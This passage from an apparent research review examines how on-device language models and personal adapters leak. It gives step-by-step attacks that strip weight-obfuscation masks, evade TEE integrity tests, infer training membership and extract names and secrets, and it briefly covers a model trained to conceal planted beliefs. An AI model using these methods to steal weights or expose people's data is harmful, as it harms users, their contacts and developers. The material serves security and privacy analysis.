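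A year after *Game of Arrows*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke the scheme in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. The scheme adds a different multiple of the same mask to each vector, so the added parts form a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector. Shuffling the columns does not change this. The mask is also conspicuous because it is a sum of hundreds of weight vectors. It is usually much longer than any one of them, so a large part of every exposed vector lies along it.

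Their attack, ArrowRevelio, takes only the exposed weights and the public base model. It has four steps:

1. Find the direction along which the exposed vectors vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into its strongest patterns. In the language and image classifiers they measured, this was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true mask.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along that direction, in both the exposed and the public weights. This removes the mask completely, whatever q was. A typical layer in these tests had 768 dimensions, so 767 remain for comparison.
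3. Match the remaining parts by cosine similarity, choosing the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total.
4. For each pair, estimate how much of the exposed vector is mask and how far the TEE scaled it. Then subtract the mask and undo the scaling.

The last step works on the exposed vector and uses the public one only as a guide, so it keeps most of what fine-tuning changed. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on six combinations of model and task, covering classification, picking out regions in medical images, and image generation. It recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden order. The copied classifiers chose the same label as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The copied image generators produced pictures with the same main subject as the originals but different details. For BERT, a small language model, the whole attack took 11.5 seconds. Unlike ArrowMatch, it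 doesn't need to query the protected model.

The language models in these tests, BERT and GPT-2, are much smaller than those that phones now store. The larger models are probably no safer, because the analysis predicts that the mask becomes easier to find as the matrices get wider.

Both attacks rely heavily on the public base model. When Liu and colleagues attacked a GPT-2 model using an independently trained model of the same architecture in place of its true base, they recovered only 0.09% of the order. A fine-tuned model is therefore harder to hide when its base is public, because the attacker already has a close approximation to every secret vector. Starting from an open model such as Gemma is convenient for an app maker but introduces this weakness. A vendor that keeps its base model secret avoids the weakness until someone extracts the base.

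### The claimed link to a hard problem

Wang and colleagues had not relied on tests alone. They argued that breaking ArrowCloak amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as the basis for encryption. In LWE, someone chooses a random public matrix A and a secret s, and publishes

b = A·s + e (mod u)

where e is a set of small random errors. "Mod u" means that numbers wrap around on reaching u, like hours on a clock. The task is to find s. Without the errors it would be ordinary algebra.

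ArrowCloak can take a similar form. The public base weights (b) equal the exposed weights (A) times a secret matrix that undoes the disguise (s), plus the difference between the public and private weights that results from fine-tuning (the errors).

Liu and colleagues show that this resemblance proves nothing about security. The most basic fault is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak as an LWE problem shows at most that a method for solving LWE would break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, just as the equation 2x = 6 is easy to solve even though it is a special case of problems that are very hard in general.

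Wang and colleagues also make an error in converting the matrices to whole numbers. They multiply every matrix by the same large factor before rounding. The product of two matrices then contains the factor twice, while the other terms contain it once, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. Wrapping around does not fix the mismatch.

Finally, LWE is hard for random instances in which the public matrix is uniformly random and the errors are independent of it, whereas in ArrowCloak both come from the same private weights. Wang and colleagues checked only whether the fine-tuning changes looked like normally distributed errors of sufficient size. Liu and colleagues repeated the check and found that all 73 protected layers of their BERT model passed, but only 1 of 48 in an image classifier and none of 128 in either image generator did. Passing did not protect the BERT model, because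 the attack still recovered its order completely.

### The cost of stronger disguises

If one mask direction is too easy to find, a developer can use more. With r directions, the TEE has to do r times as much correction. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

| Mask directions | Copy agrees with the original | TEE's correction work, as a share of doing all the protected multiplications itself |
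|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible labels, 48% agreement is no better than guessing, so 512 directions protect what the model does. But with that many, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics processor. These shares are counts of operations, and actual delays would depend on the hardware. Even at 512 directions, the attack recovered 99.98% of the hidden order, but it failed because too much of each vector lay within the mask for the attacker to separate the two.

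Combining different kinds of disguise does not help much either. Zhou and colleagues showed that seven published schemes disguise weights using only four operations: scaling, shuffling, altering a small share of the weights, and adding a low-rank mask. Any combination of these operations fits one general formula, and their attack, Collapse, breaks disguises of that form.

Several of these schemes change their secret numbers every few rounds to stop an attacker from building up observations. Collapse exploits these changes, because each one gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights, and comparing four versions is enough to separate the masks from the weights. Across ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights, the attacker's copies averaged about 90% accuracy against each of the schemes tested, including ArrowCloak and *LoRO*. Copies of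 unprotected weights averaged 91%, and copies made without the exposed weights averaged 62.5%.

Zhou and colleagues then proposed a stronger disguise that blends each vector with others and also mixes the rows of the matrix. On average, Collapse did no better against this disguise than an attacker who ignored the exposed weights. It did noticeably better in two of nine tests, both on the same model with half a billion weights, where its accuracy was 66.9% compared with 51.2%, and 70.8% compared with 62.1%. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is secure in general, because they tested it only against the unmodified Collapse, which they built to break other disguises. ArrowCloak had looked about as good when its designers had tested it only against ArrowMatch.

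*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that needs no public model, so keeping the base model secret would not protect every scheme. Some systems disguise the data passing through the model, as well as the weights, by adding random noise to the data before it reaches the graphics processor. The TEE must later subtract the noise's effect, and calculating that effect for fresh noise is too slow. The practical shortcut is to prepare a small, fixed set of noise vectors and their effects at start-up, then mix them in new proportions each time.

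However the TEE mixes the original set of noise vectors, the results stay within the few dimensions that the set spans. An attacker who collects enough exchanges can work out those dimensions, filter out the noise and recover the secret order of the weights. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in about six minutes. The same flaw defeats a safeguard against tampering, in which the TEE slips test inputs with known answers into the graphics processor's work. One system builds all its tests from 10 fixed inputs, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify everything else.

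Wang, Guan and colleagues write in *SLIM* that existing obfuscation schemes either offer security guarantees but are slow, or are efficient but insecure. The record since 2025 supports them. For a developer whose weights are worth stealing, running the whole model inside a TEE with access to the accelerator seems the better choice, because its security does not depend on obfuscation that the device's owner can study for as long as they like.

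### Whom the secure hardware serves

In nearly all of this research, the adversary is the device's owner, so the defenses are meant to hide the model's weights from the person who paid for the hardware. *TZ-LLM* names "a curious user" alongside malicious apps, and Wang and colleagues assume that users will follow the rules of the system while trying to steal the model.

The same hardware could also protect the phone's owner. A personal adapter holds information about its user, and the main threats to that user are thieves, malicious apps and anyone else who breaks into the operating system. If the phone decrypted the adapter only inside the TEE, taking over the operating system would not be enough to read it. *TZ-LLM* also keeps the model's intermediate results in secure memory, which would protect some traces of the user's conversations, but not the prompts on their way in, since they come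 from an ordinary app.

Vendors can also defend secrecy on privacy grounds. A company that cannot protect a valuable model on the phone may keep it on a server, where users must send their prompts. This argument is reasonable for specialised models trained on costly data, but weaker for general assistants, because anyone can already run an open model such as Gemma locally.

Keeping weights secret can conflict with the owner's interest in knowing what the device is doing. Sun and colleagues had to search the memory of their own phones to show that apps were leaking their models. If the models had run inside a TEE, that search would have found nothing, and outsiders could not have examined the weights for customers' records either. A user whose personal adapter was in the TEE might also be unable to check what it had retained or move it to a new phone.

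Which of these interests prevails depends on who chooses the programs that run in the TEE and who controls the keys. *TZ-LLM* requires changes to the secure operating system and to the core of the ordinary one, which on most phones only the manufacturer can make. The manufacturer could also have the hardware attest to the phone's software and withhold the key if the owner had modified that software. A fairer arrangement for a personal adapter would let the user's passcode unlock the key, and let the user, but not other apps, inspect or export the adapter. This would not work for a vendor's secret weights, because an owner who can inspect them in full can also copy them.

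## What fine-tuned weights reveal about the people in their training data

An attacker who copies a fine-tuned model or an adapter gets a file of numbers, not the messages or records used to train it. The third premise of the privacy argument is that no one with access to those numbers can learn anything about the user's data from them. Experiments on this point appear to contradict each other, largely because researchers use "memorisation" to mean different things.

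### Four meanings of memorisation

Verbatim memorisation means a model can reproduce part of its training text word for word. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, count a text as memorised if it appears in the fine-tuning data and some prompt makes the model generate it with high probability. An attacker who finds such a prompt can learn information they didn't already have, such as a phone number.

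In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Even a yes-or-no answer can be sensitive. If a clinic trained the model on its patients' letters, a "yes" means the writer was a patient there.

An attacker can also learn the topic or traits of the data without recovering any record. They might discover that a user often writes about a particular illness, or that a company trained its model on customer complaints.

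Finally, a model can learn a user's habits, such as their tone or the tags they give to films, which is the purpose of a personal adapter. Because habits carry over to new text, a model that has learned only habits should do about as well on the user's new messages as on the ones in its training data. A large gap between the two suggests that it has memorised some of the training messages. Even without such a gap, the adapter contains personal information, as Geyko and colleagues showed by giving users somebody else's adapter.

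These meanings overlap. Suppose a phone's keyboard completes "I live at" with the user's home address. If the phone had just added an old message containing the address to the prompt, the completion is not evidence that the weights store it. If the base model gives the same completion without the adapter, the fine-tuning is not responsible. But if only the adapted model gives it, and the address is not in the prompt, this is verbatim memorisation. It is also a habit, because the user types the address every week, so removing any one message from the training data would not change the completion. The user may find the completion useful, but a thief who types "I live at" would also get the address.

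A harder case arises when a friend writes that she has lost her job and the user quotes her message in a reply. Developers often train a model to predict only the replies, with the earlier messages as input. Training then does not directly push the model to reproduce the friend's original message, but it does push the model to reproduce the quotation, because that is part of the reply. If the model memorises her words, a record from the user's history exposes the friend.

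### How researchers measure each kind

For secrets with a known format, such as a PIN, researchers can use a measure called exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019. They list every possible secret, rank the list by the probability that the model assigns to each, and calculate

exposure = log2(number of candidates) − log2(rank of the true secret)

There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so the exposure of the true PIN is log2 of 10,000, about 13.3, minus log2 of its rank among them. If it ranks first, the exposure is 13.3 bits, the highest possible. At rank 100 it is 6.6 bits, and at rank 5,000 it is 1 bit. A model that had never seen a randomly chosen PIN would average about 1.4 bits, so a small positive value is not a sign of memorisation.

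Exposure can detect a secret that the model would almost never write, because it depends on the secret's rank among the possible alternatives and not on what the model generates. How much a rank helps an attacker depends on how many guesses they have. An attacker who tries candidates in order will reach a secret ranked 100th if a copied file allows millions of guesses, but not if a lock allows only ten. Exposure does not work for ordinary messages, because nobody can list all the possible ones.

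For free text, researchers usually have the model generate text and compare it with the training data. The strictest comparison counts only exact copies. Plagiarism detectors also catch paraphrases and summaries. An even looser method converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the cosine similarity between the lists. Wang and Li treat a similarity above 0.8 as a close match to a training text.

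Membership tests usually start from the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Models tend to have a lower loss on texts they were trained on. But they also have a low loss on any text that is easy to predict, so an attacker with only the fine-tuned model can mistake a common phrase for a training record. An attacker who also has the base model can correct for this by calculating

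score = loss under the base model − loss under the fine-tuned model

Comparing a message's loss under the base and fine-tuned models can help identify training data that the fine-tuned loss alone would miss. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss from 4.1 to 2.9 for a message about a kidney biopsy that was in the training data, and from 1.3 to 1.2 for a birthday greeting that was not. The larger drop for the biopsy message suggests that it was the training record, even though the greeting has the lower loss under the fine-tuned model. An adapter cannot run without its base model, so anyone who can run a stolen adapter can also make this comparison.

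Researchers summarise how well such a score works with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Adapters that rarely copy their training text

Wang and Li tested whether GPT-2, an older language model, copies text from its fine-tuning data. They used four sizes of the model, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and fine-tuned each for ten passes over scientific papers from 2023, which could not have been in GPT-2's original training data. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and varied how often each paper appeared in the data, up to 20 times. Each fine-tuned model then generated 1,000 texts from a blank prompt, and a plagiarism detector compared these with the training papers.

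When models were fully fine-tuned on papers that appeared 20 times each, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of their outputs. With LoRA, it found almost none, regardless of model size or the number of repeats. Most outputs from the LoRA models had a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.5 to the nearest training paper.

Wang and Li also trained adapters for two Llama 3 models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on ChatDoctor. This collection of 112,000 patients' questions with doctors' replies is much closer to private data. For the larger model, fewer than five of the generated texts passed the 0.8 threshold.

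This is good evidence that a LoRA adapter will not readily write out its training data unprompted, but weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. A blank prompt uses no knowledge of the training data, while an attacker who knows how a message begins can prompt the model with its opening words. Wang and Li say it remains unclear whether more advanced extraction methods would succeed.

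Some of the models may also have memorised little that could leak. When Wang and Li trained GPT-2 on the medical dialogues with LoRA, its word overlap with the real replies hardly changed: it was 0.081 before training and 0.081 to 0.082 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Llama models did improve at the task, but the adapted versions of the 1-billion-weight model wrote texts that were typically less similar to the training data than the same model's texts before fine-tuning. The model could not have memorised data it had not yet seen, so typical similarity seems a poor guide to what the adapters had stored.

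### Membership inference against adapters

Some earlier research had also suggested that LoRA resists membership inference. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, argue that one such study tried only a single attack. They used fifteen, including five that improve existing attacks by adding the comparison with the base model. Their attacker has the full weights of both models but does not know the training settings or what kind of data the developer used.

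The team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), Pythia (2.8 billion) and Llama 2 (7 billion) on 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations or 8,000 medical exam questions. For each test, they randomly drew 512 records from the training data and 512 from the rest of the same collection. A random split matters because some studies of membership in base models' training data had compared older texts with newer ones, which a program could tell apart by their content without using the model. With a random split, attacks on base models' original training data do little better than guessing.

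Attacks on the fine-tuning data did better. The table gives the AUC for two attacks on Llama 2 after three passes over the data. The second attack, Min-K%++, uses only the words the model predicted worst, and compares the probability of each with those of the alternatives.

| Attack on Llama 2 | News articles | Chatbot conversations | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, fine-tuned model only | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
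| Loss, compared with the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Min-K%++, fine-tuned model only | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++, compared with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

Ran and colleagues call three passes a conservative setting because the models still performed well on new text. With ten passes, the models overfitted (fitted the training records at the expense of new ones), and the best AUC approached 1 in some cases. However, 0.775 was the AUC of the best attack on the most vulnerable of the three models. On the news articles, the best AUC was 0.721 for Pythia and 0.603 for GPT-2 XL.

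An AUC of 0.775 is well above chance but too low to establish with confidence whether a single record was in the training data. Half of the candidates in the experiment were training records, whereas a real attacker may be looking for one training record among thousands of candidates.

### Personal adapters and the gap between old and new records

Unlike these two experiments, *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained each adapter on one person's data. Each adapter, built for the 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, learned to write scientific abstracts in one researcher's style from a title and keywords. Kim and Kim divided each researcher's papers into five periods and updated the adapter for each new period, training only on the 30% of papers that scored highest for novelty.

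To look for memorisation, the study compared the abstracts that the adapters wrote for papers in their training data with those they wrote for held-out papers by the same researchers. Across 20 researchers, the average word overlap with the real abstract was 0.261 for both groups. A second measure, which also takes word order into account, was 0.135 for both. The gap between the groups did not grow over time either. If the adapters had stored whole abstracts and could recall them from a title, the papers used in training should have scored much higher.

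This rules out wholesale copying in that experiment, but small effects could have gone unnoticed. SPRInG does not choose its training papers at random, so the two groups may have differed in difficulty. The scores are also puzzlingly low, given that Gemma scored 0.300 without any adapter in a separate test on 20 researchers. It is therefore unclear how well the adapters were working when Kim and Kim checked them for memorisation. They also did not attempt an attack.

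SPRInG decides which papers are novel partly by comparing the probability of each abstract under the base model with its probability under the adapted one. If the adapted model already predicts an abstract much better, SPRInG treats its content as learned and gives it a lower priority. Attackers use the same comparison for membership inference. Applying it to the two groups of papers would have been a more sensitive test than comparing the quality of generated abstracts.

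SPRInG also has a more obvious privacy problem, because it stores up to 50 of the user's past records as plain text for the model to use when generating text. Anyone who copies this 0.3 MB store along with the adapter can read those records in full, regardless of what can be extracted from the weights.

### How far the measures explain the disagreement

The three results are compatible. Fine-tuning can make a record noticeably easier for the model to predict without making the model likely to ever write it out. Membership inference detects the improvement in prediction, while Wang and Li's test detects only what the model writes. The number of training passes cannot explain the difference, because Wang and Li trained GPT-2 for ten passes, the number at which membership inference worked best for Ran and colleagues.

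An older result also suggests that how much memorisation researchers find depends on how they measure it. Wang and Li describe a 2022 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who used exposure and membership inference and found the most memorisation when they trained only the model's final layer. Wang and Li looked for plagiarism instead, and found almost none when they trained only the last few layers.

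The measures are only part of the explanation. Wang and Li attached their adapters to the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate each word to the others, and so did Kim and Kim. Ran and colleagues also used other layers. When they used only the attention layers in Llama 2, the best AUC on news articles fell from 0.765 to 0.597. Membership inference might therefore have been fairly weak against the adapters in the other two studies. None of the three teams ran both a copying test and a membership test on the same adapter, which would show directly how much each factor contributes.

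### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Membership inference requires a record to test. Several newer methods don't need one and try to work out what the fine-tuning data contained from the differences between the base model and the fine-tuned one.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, search a large collection of public text for documents that could have produced the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning. They subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the direction in which training moved the model. For each public document, they then calculate the direction in which training on it would move the weights, using only the last layer to save time. Their program selects documents one by one, each time adding the one that brings the combined direction as close as possible to the observed direction.

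On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the chosen Wikipedia passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. The chosen passages were useful substitutes, but they were only slightly closer in meaning to the real data than random ones were, with an average distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11. A set made up entirely of real training records had a distance of about 0.69. The method can find real training records only if they are already in the collection being searched, so it is a poor way to discover private messages, though it might help someone who has a large mailbox and wants to know which parts of it the user trained on.

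Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, get the model to write about its own training data. Their method, contrastive decoding diffing, needs the probabilities that both models assign to each possible next word, but not the weights. It chooses words according to

(1 + β) · log(fine-tuned probability) − β · log(base probability)

where β sets how strongly to favour the words that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "the" a probability of 0.4 and "Warfarin", a blood thinner, a probability of 0.2. The fine-tuned model alone would choose "the" twice as often. If the base model gave them 0.4 and 0.01, then with β = 1 the weight for "the" is 0.4²/0.4 = 0.4 and the weight for "Warfarin" is 0.2²/0.01 = 4. The method now chooses the drug's name ten times as often as "the". To avoid nonsense, it ignores any word with less than a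 tenth of the probability of the fine-tuned model's top choice.

The attacker leaves out the usual chat formatting and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In", so they do not need to know the subject. Brzozowski and colleagues tried this on adapters for four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Other researchers had trained these adapters on invented documents about five subjects, including a drug approval and a vote on abortion in Kansas. After 50 short generations per model, another language model summarised the output and a grader checked the summary for specific facts. The average grade was at least 4 out of 5 in 16 of 20 cases. A grade of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms.

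Brzozowski and colleagues also tested LoRA adapters, so their result limits the reassurance from Wang and Li's experiment. Both teams started with little or no prompt, but Brzozowski and colleagues also used the base model to amplify what fine-tuning had changed. They recovered names and figures, not whole passages, and the training documents repeated the same few facts. The nearest equivalents in a personal history are details such as a home address or a partner's name. Something the user mentioned only once would probably be much harder to recover.

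*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning without generating any text. It runs both versions on about 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and, at each of the first 30 positions in a sample, lists the 100 words or word fragments whose scores rose most. Those that appear on the most lists are likely to reflect the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in the middle of an unrelated article. The method still worked when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

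Kocher and colleagues also examined a 70-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs and then to conceal them. The most frequent words pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. Running the models on Spanish text revealed another belief, about colour words in Spanish answers. An attacker who knows a little about a user could likewise choose text more likely to reveal what the adapter has learned.

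*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. The researchers created 4,660 fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known hidden topic, and trained the adapter to make them all answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. In one test on 100 new versions, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. When the same models were asked 20 ordinary questions without the adapter, the score was 1.38.

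The extra adapter is expensive to create, but it works on fine-tuned versions that its makers have never seen. Millions of people have the same base model on their phones, so an attacker who built one such tool could use it on many people's adapters. For now, it transfers badly between tasks. The version that named hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and the version that summarised stories was useless for naming hidden topics.

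| Method | What the attacker needs | What it recovers | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Both sets of weights, some training details and a large text collection | Public documents with a similar training effect | Public news, reviews and web pages |
| Brzozowski and colleagues | Word probabilities from both models | Repeated names, numbers and facts | Invented documents; public reasoning exercises |
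| Kocher and colleagues | Word scores from both models on ordinary text | Words that indicate topics | Invented facts and planted beliefs |
| Goel and colleagues | The ability to attach an adapter, and thousands of fine-tuned models to train it | A short description of the topic | Planted topics and invented news stories |

None of the four teams tested its method on one person's private messages. A real message history covers many subjects and repeats few of them, so the methods may work less well on it than on data with a narrow theme. An app that can only send prompts to the phone's model and read the replies could not use any of the four methods as published, because it has neither the weights nor the word probabilities. Someone who has copied both the base model and the adapter could use all four.

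### People other than the user

Personal data is rarely about only one person. Each ChatDoctor record contains a patient's question and a doctor's reply. Kim and Kim selected researchers with more than 500 publications. Scientists that prolific usually have co-authors, so one researcher's adapter is also trained on the co-authors' writing. On a phone, much of the training data would be messages from relatives, colleagues and friends.

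Fine-tuned weights can contain information about a person who is not the subject of the training data. Nobody intended the models studied by Brzozowski and colleagues to learn about Dr Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert, but the method kept producing her, as a baking researcher, a drug regulator, a chief technology officer, a political researcher and a materials chemist. The language model that wrote the training documents had repeatedly used her name for an expert, and in four of the five subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. In the same way, an adapter meant to learn how a user writes could learn the name of the user's sister because she appears in many of the messages.

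The sister has less control over this than the user does. She may not know that the adapter exists, and deleting her copy of a conversation doesn't affect the user's copy or weights already trained on it. She also faces different potential attackers. The user might not mind a partner reading the suggestions on their phone, but the sister might mind very much if she had asked the user to keep a secret.

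Membership inference is easier here because everyone in a conversation has a copy of it. A former friend who obtained the adapter could test whether it was trained on particular messages, without having seen the rest of the user's history.

### Who would have to hold the device

The third premise is false as a general statement about fine-tuned weights. Researchers have used LoRA adapters to infer whether particular records were in the training data, and have recovered specific names and figures from them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026)*, a study of language models on local hardware, also lists continued training on the device as a source of privacy leaks. How much this matters depends on who can access the weights.

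The people most exposed are customers whose records were used to train an adapter that an app maker sends to every user, because an attacker who uses the app can copy the weights from their own device. Ran and colleagues assumed nearly the same situation, with the developer publishing the adapter and the base model available to anyone. An attacker with the weights can test as often as they like whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

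A personal adapter is most useful to a thief who cannot read the messages it was trained on, because the user has deleted them or the thief has only some of the phone's files. It is also easy to steal, since Kim and Kim's adapters take up only 6 to 12 MB each. Thieves mostly want account numbers, passwords and addresses, so verbatim memorisation is the main danger. Wang and Li's results suggest that it is uncommon in LoRA adapters, but the results do not cover a password that the user has typed into dozens of messages.

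A partner who knows the passcode could type the start of a sentence and see how the phone completes it. This requires no technical skill or access to the model's weights or probabilities, and a partner knows which names and subjects to try. The risk is greatest when the user has deleted messages, for example to a lawyer or a shelter, and assumes that no trace of them remains on the phone. A suggested name would not prove that the user had written to that person, but a suspicious or violent partner might act on it anyway.

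An employer that manages a work laptop may be able to copy both the adapter and its base model, and it already has many of the documents employees might have handled. Suppose it wants to know which of 100 employees had a leaked memo in their files, and only one did. A test with an AUC of about 0.775 might flag 70% of the adapters trained on the memo and 30% of the others. The employer would probably identify the right person, but it would also flag about 30 employees who never had the memo. Testing many related documents could give a clearer answer, if the employee's history contained them.

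Investigators have similar tools and a stronger reason to use them when a suspect has deleted a conversation. They can often get the other person's copy and test whether the suspect's adapter learned from it. They could also use contrastive decoding to look for names. This might produce useful leads, but the results would be dangerous to use as evidence. In the documents about baking, the name Elena Rodriguez appeared in 0.5% of the training texts but 49% of the texts the models generated. An investigator who used that output to rank the suspect's contacts would have greatly overestimated her importance.

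## Limiting and deleting what a model has memorised

Anyone who copies fine-tuned weights can learn only what training put into them. A developer can limit this by using a training method that keeps individual records out of the weights, or by storing personal data separately, where the user can delete it. Removing data from the weights after training is much harder.

### What differential privacy guarantees

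Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record or person can change the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them lacks Ann's record. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so each dataset could lead to many different models. A training program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

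Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S might be the set of all models that complete "Ann lives at" with her address. If δ (delta) is 0, adding Ann's record to the training data can make training at most e^ε times as likely to produce one of these models. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit, and developers set it very low.

If an observer starts with a 50% estimate that Ann's record was in the data, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) when δ = 0. The limit is lower for an observer who starts with a lower estimate.

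| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 96% |

These ceilings hold even for the best possible attack by someone who already knows every other record. Real attacks are usually much less successful, so a model with a large ε may still be fairly private, but the developer has not proved that it is. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything a model could learn without Ann's record, such as an address that her friends mention.

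### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, each record produces a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change the weights to predict that record better. An unusual record can produce a very large gradient and so have a large effect on the model.

At each step, differentially private training clips every gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to the limit, and uses the result to update the weights. It also tracks the total privacy loss, which grows with each step, so longer training means a larger ε or more noise.

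If the limit is too low, clipping discards useful information, and if it is too high, the program has to add more noise. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues) describes a way to adjust the limit during training.

Hiding one record takes the same amount of noise whether the program adds up 100 gradients or 10,000. With 10,000, the noise is small compared with what the records have in common, but still large compared with what any one record adds. Differential privacy therefore works best with data from many people.

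### Protecting a record or a person

The guarantee protects single records if D′ leaves out just one message. It is much stronger if D′ leaves out everything Ann wrote, because it then protects her as a person.

Protecting each record separately is often not enough because people repeat sensitive information. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2026) picked out 125 sensitive passages, such as phone numbers and login details, in emails from the energy company Enron. About 54% occurred more than once. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records. If each message has an ε of 0.5, a password that appears in 30 messages has an ε of 15, which is almost no guarantee.

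Protecting the person is the right goal for a model that many people share. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes the effect as preventing the memorisation of data "unique to one or a few users". But a personal adapter is meant to learn exactly what is unique to one user. All of its training data comes from one person, so the guarantee would require the phone to produce almost the same adapter with or without that person's data.

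The inequality limits how much such an adapter could learn. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it could hold on average at most 1.44 bits of information about its user, less than the answers to two yes-or-no questions. Even ε = 8 would allow only about 11.5 bits. An adapter with that guarantee would be safe to lose but could learn very little about how its user writes.

Protecting single records avoids this problem. The adapter can still learn how the user signs off, because hundreds of messages contain the sign-off, while the noise hides an account number that appears once. The main drawback is that one person has few records. Half of the users in Geyko and colleagues' film test had 36 or fewer, and noise that hides one record among 36 would probably also hide much of what the others have in common.

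A phone could also protect the user's contacts by treating all messages involving one contact as a unit. This would work for an acquaintance with a dozen messages, but not for a partner who accounts for half the history, because removing the partner's messages would also change the habits the adapter is supposed to learn. The phone would also have to find every message about a contact, including those in which someone else mentions them.

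### Learning from many phones without collecting their data

Federated learning lets a company train one shared model on data that stays on users' devices. The server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and sends back the change in the weights. The server then averages these changes to make the next version. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) dates the method to about 2016 and describes its purpose as data minimisation, since the company collects only narrow updates and combines them immediately. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) gives as one example Android's text selection feature, which predicts how much text the user wants to select.

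Federated learning meets only the first of the privacy argument's two premises. Training happens on the device, but the phone sends out changes to the weights. These changes can reveal a lot about the training data. In logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes, the gradient for one record is a scaled copy of the numbers that describe the record. If those numbers count the words in a message, anyone who sees the gradient can tell which words the message contains.

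Other participants can also learn about the data from the shared model. Rashid and colleagues simulated 100 participants, with 20 taking part in each of 700 rounds, and planted 200 invented secrets in the data, such as phone and credit card numbers. The attacker was an ordinary participant who knew roughly what kind of sentence came before each secret. A snapshot from a round in which the victim took part revealed more than the final model, because later rounds partly overwrote what the model had learned from the victim. An attacker who keeps old snapshots can therefore recover data that the final model no longer reveals.

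The attacker also altered the weights to strengthen the model's memory of unusual text. On Gemma, with 2 billion weights, the attacker recovered 125 of the 200 secrets by altering the weights only after training, and 137 by also sending altered updates during training. When the server passively helped by sharing the victims' updates, the attacker recovered 142, or 71%. In the Enron emails, the best attack recovered 80 of the 125 real sensitive passages. Rashid and colleagues counted a success if the secret was among the model's three best guesses, and they planted secrets up to 50 times, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for a number that someone typed once.

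The participants trained LoRA adapters for Gemma, so the result shows that an attacker who can tamper with the weights and knows how a sentence begins can make adapters reproduce secrets word for word. This also makes it less reassuring that Wang and Li found almost no copying when they started from a blank prompt.

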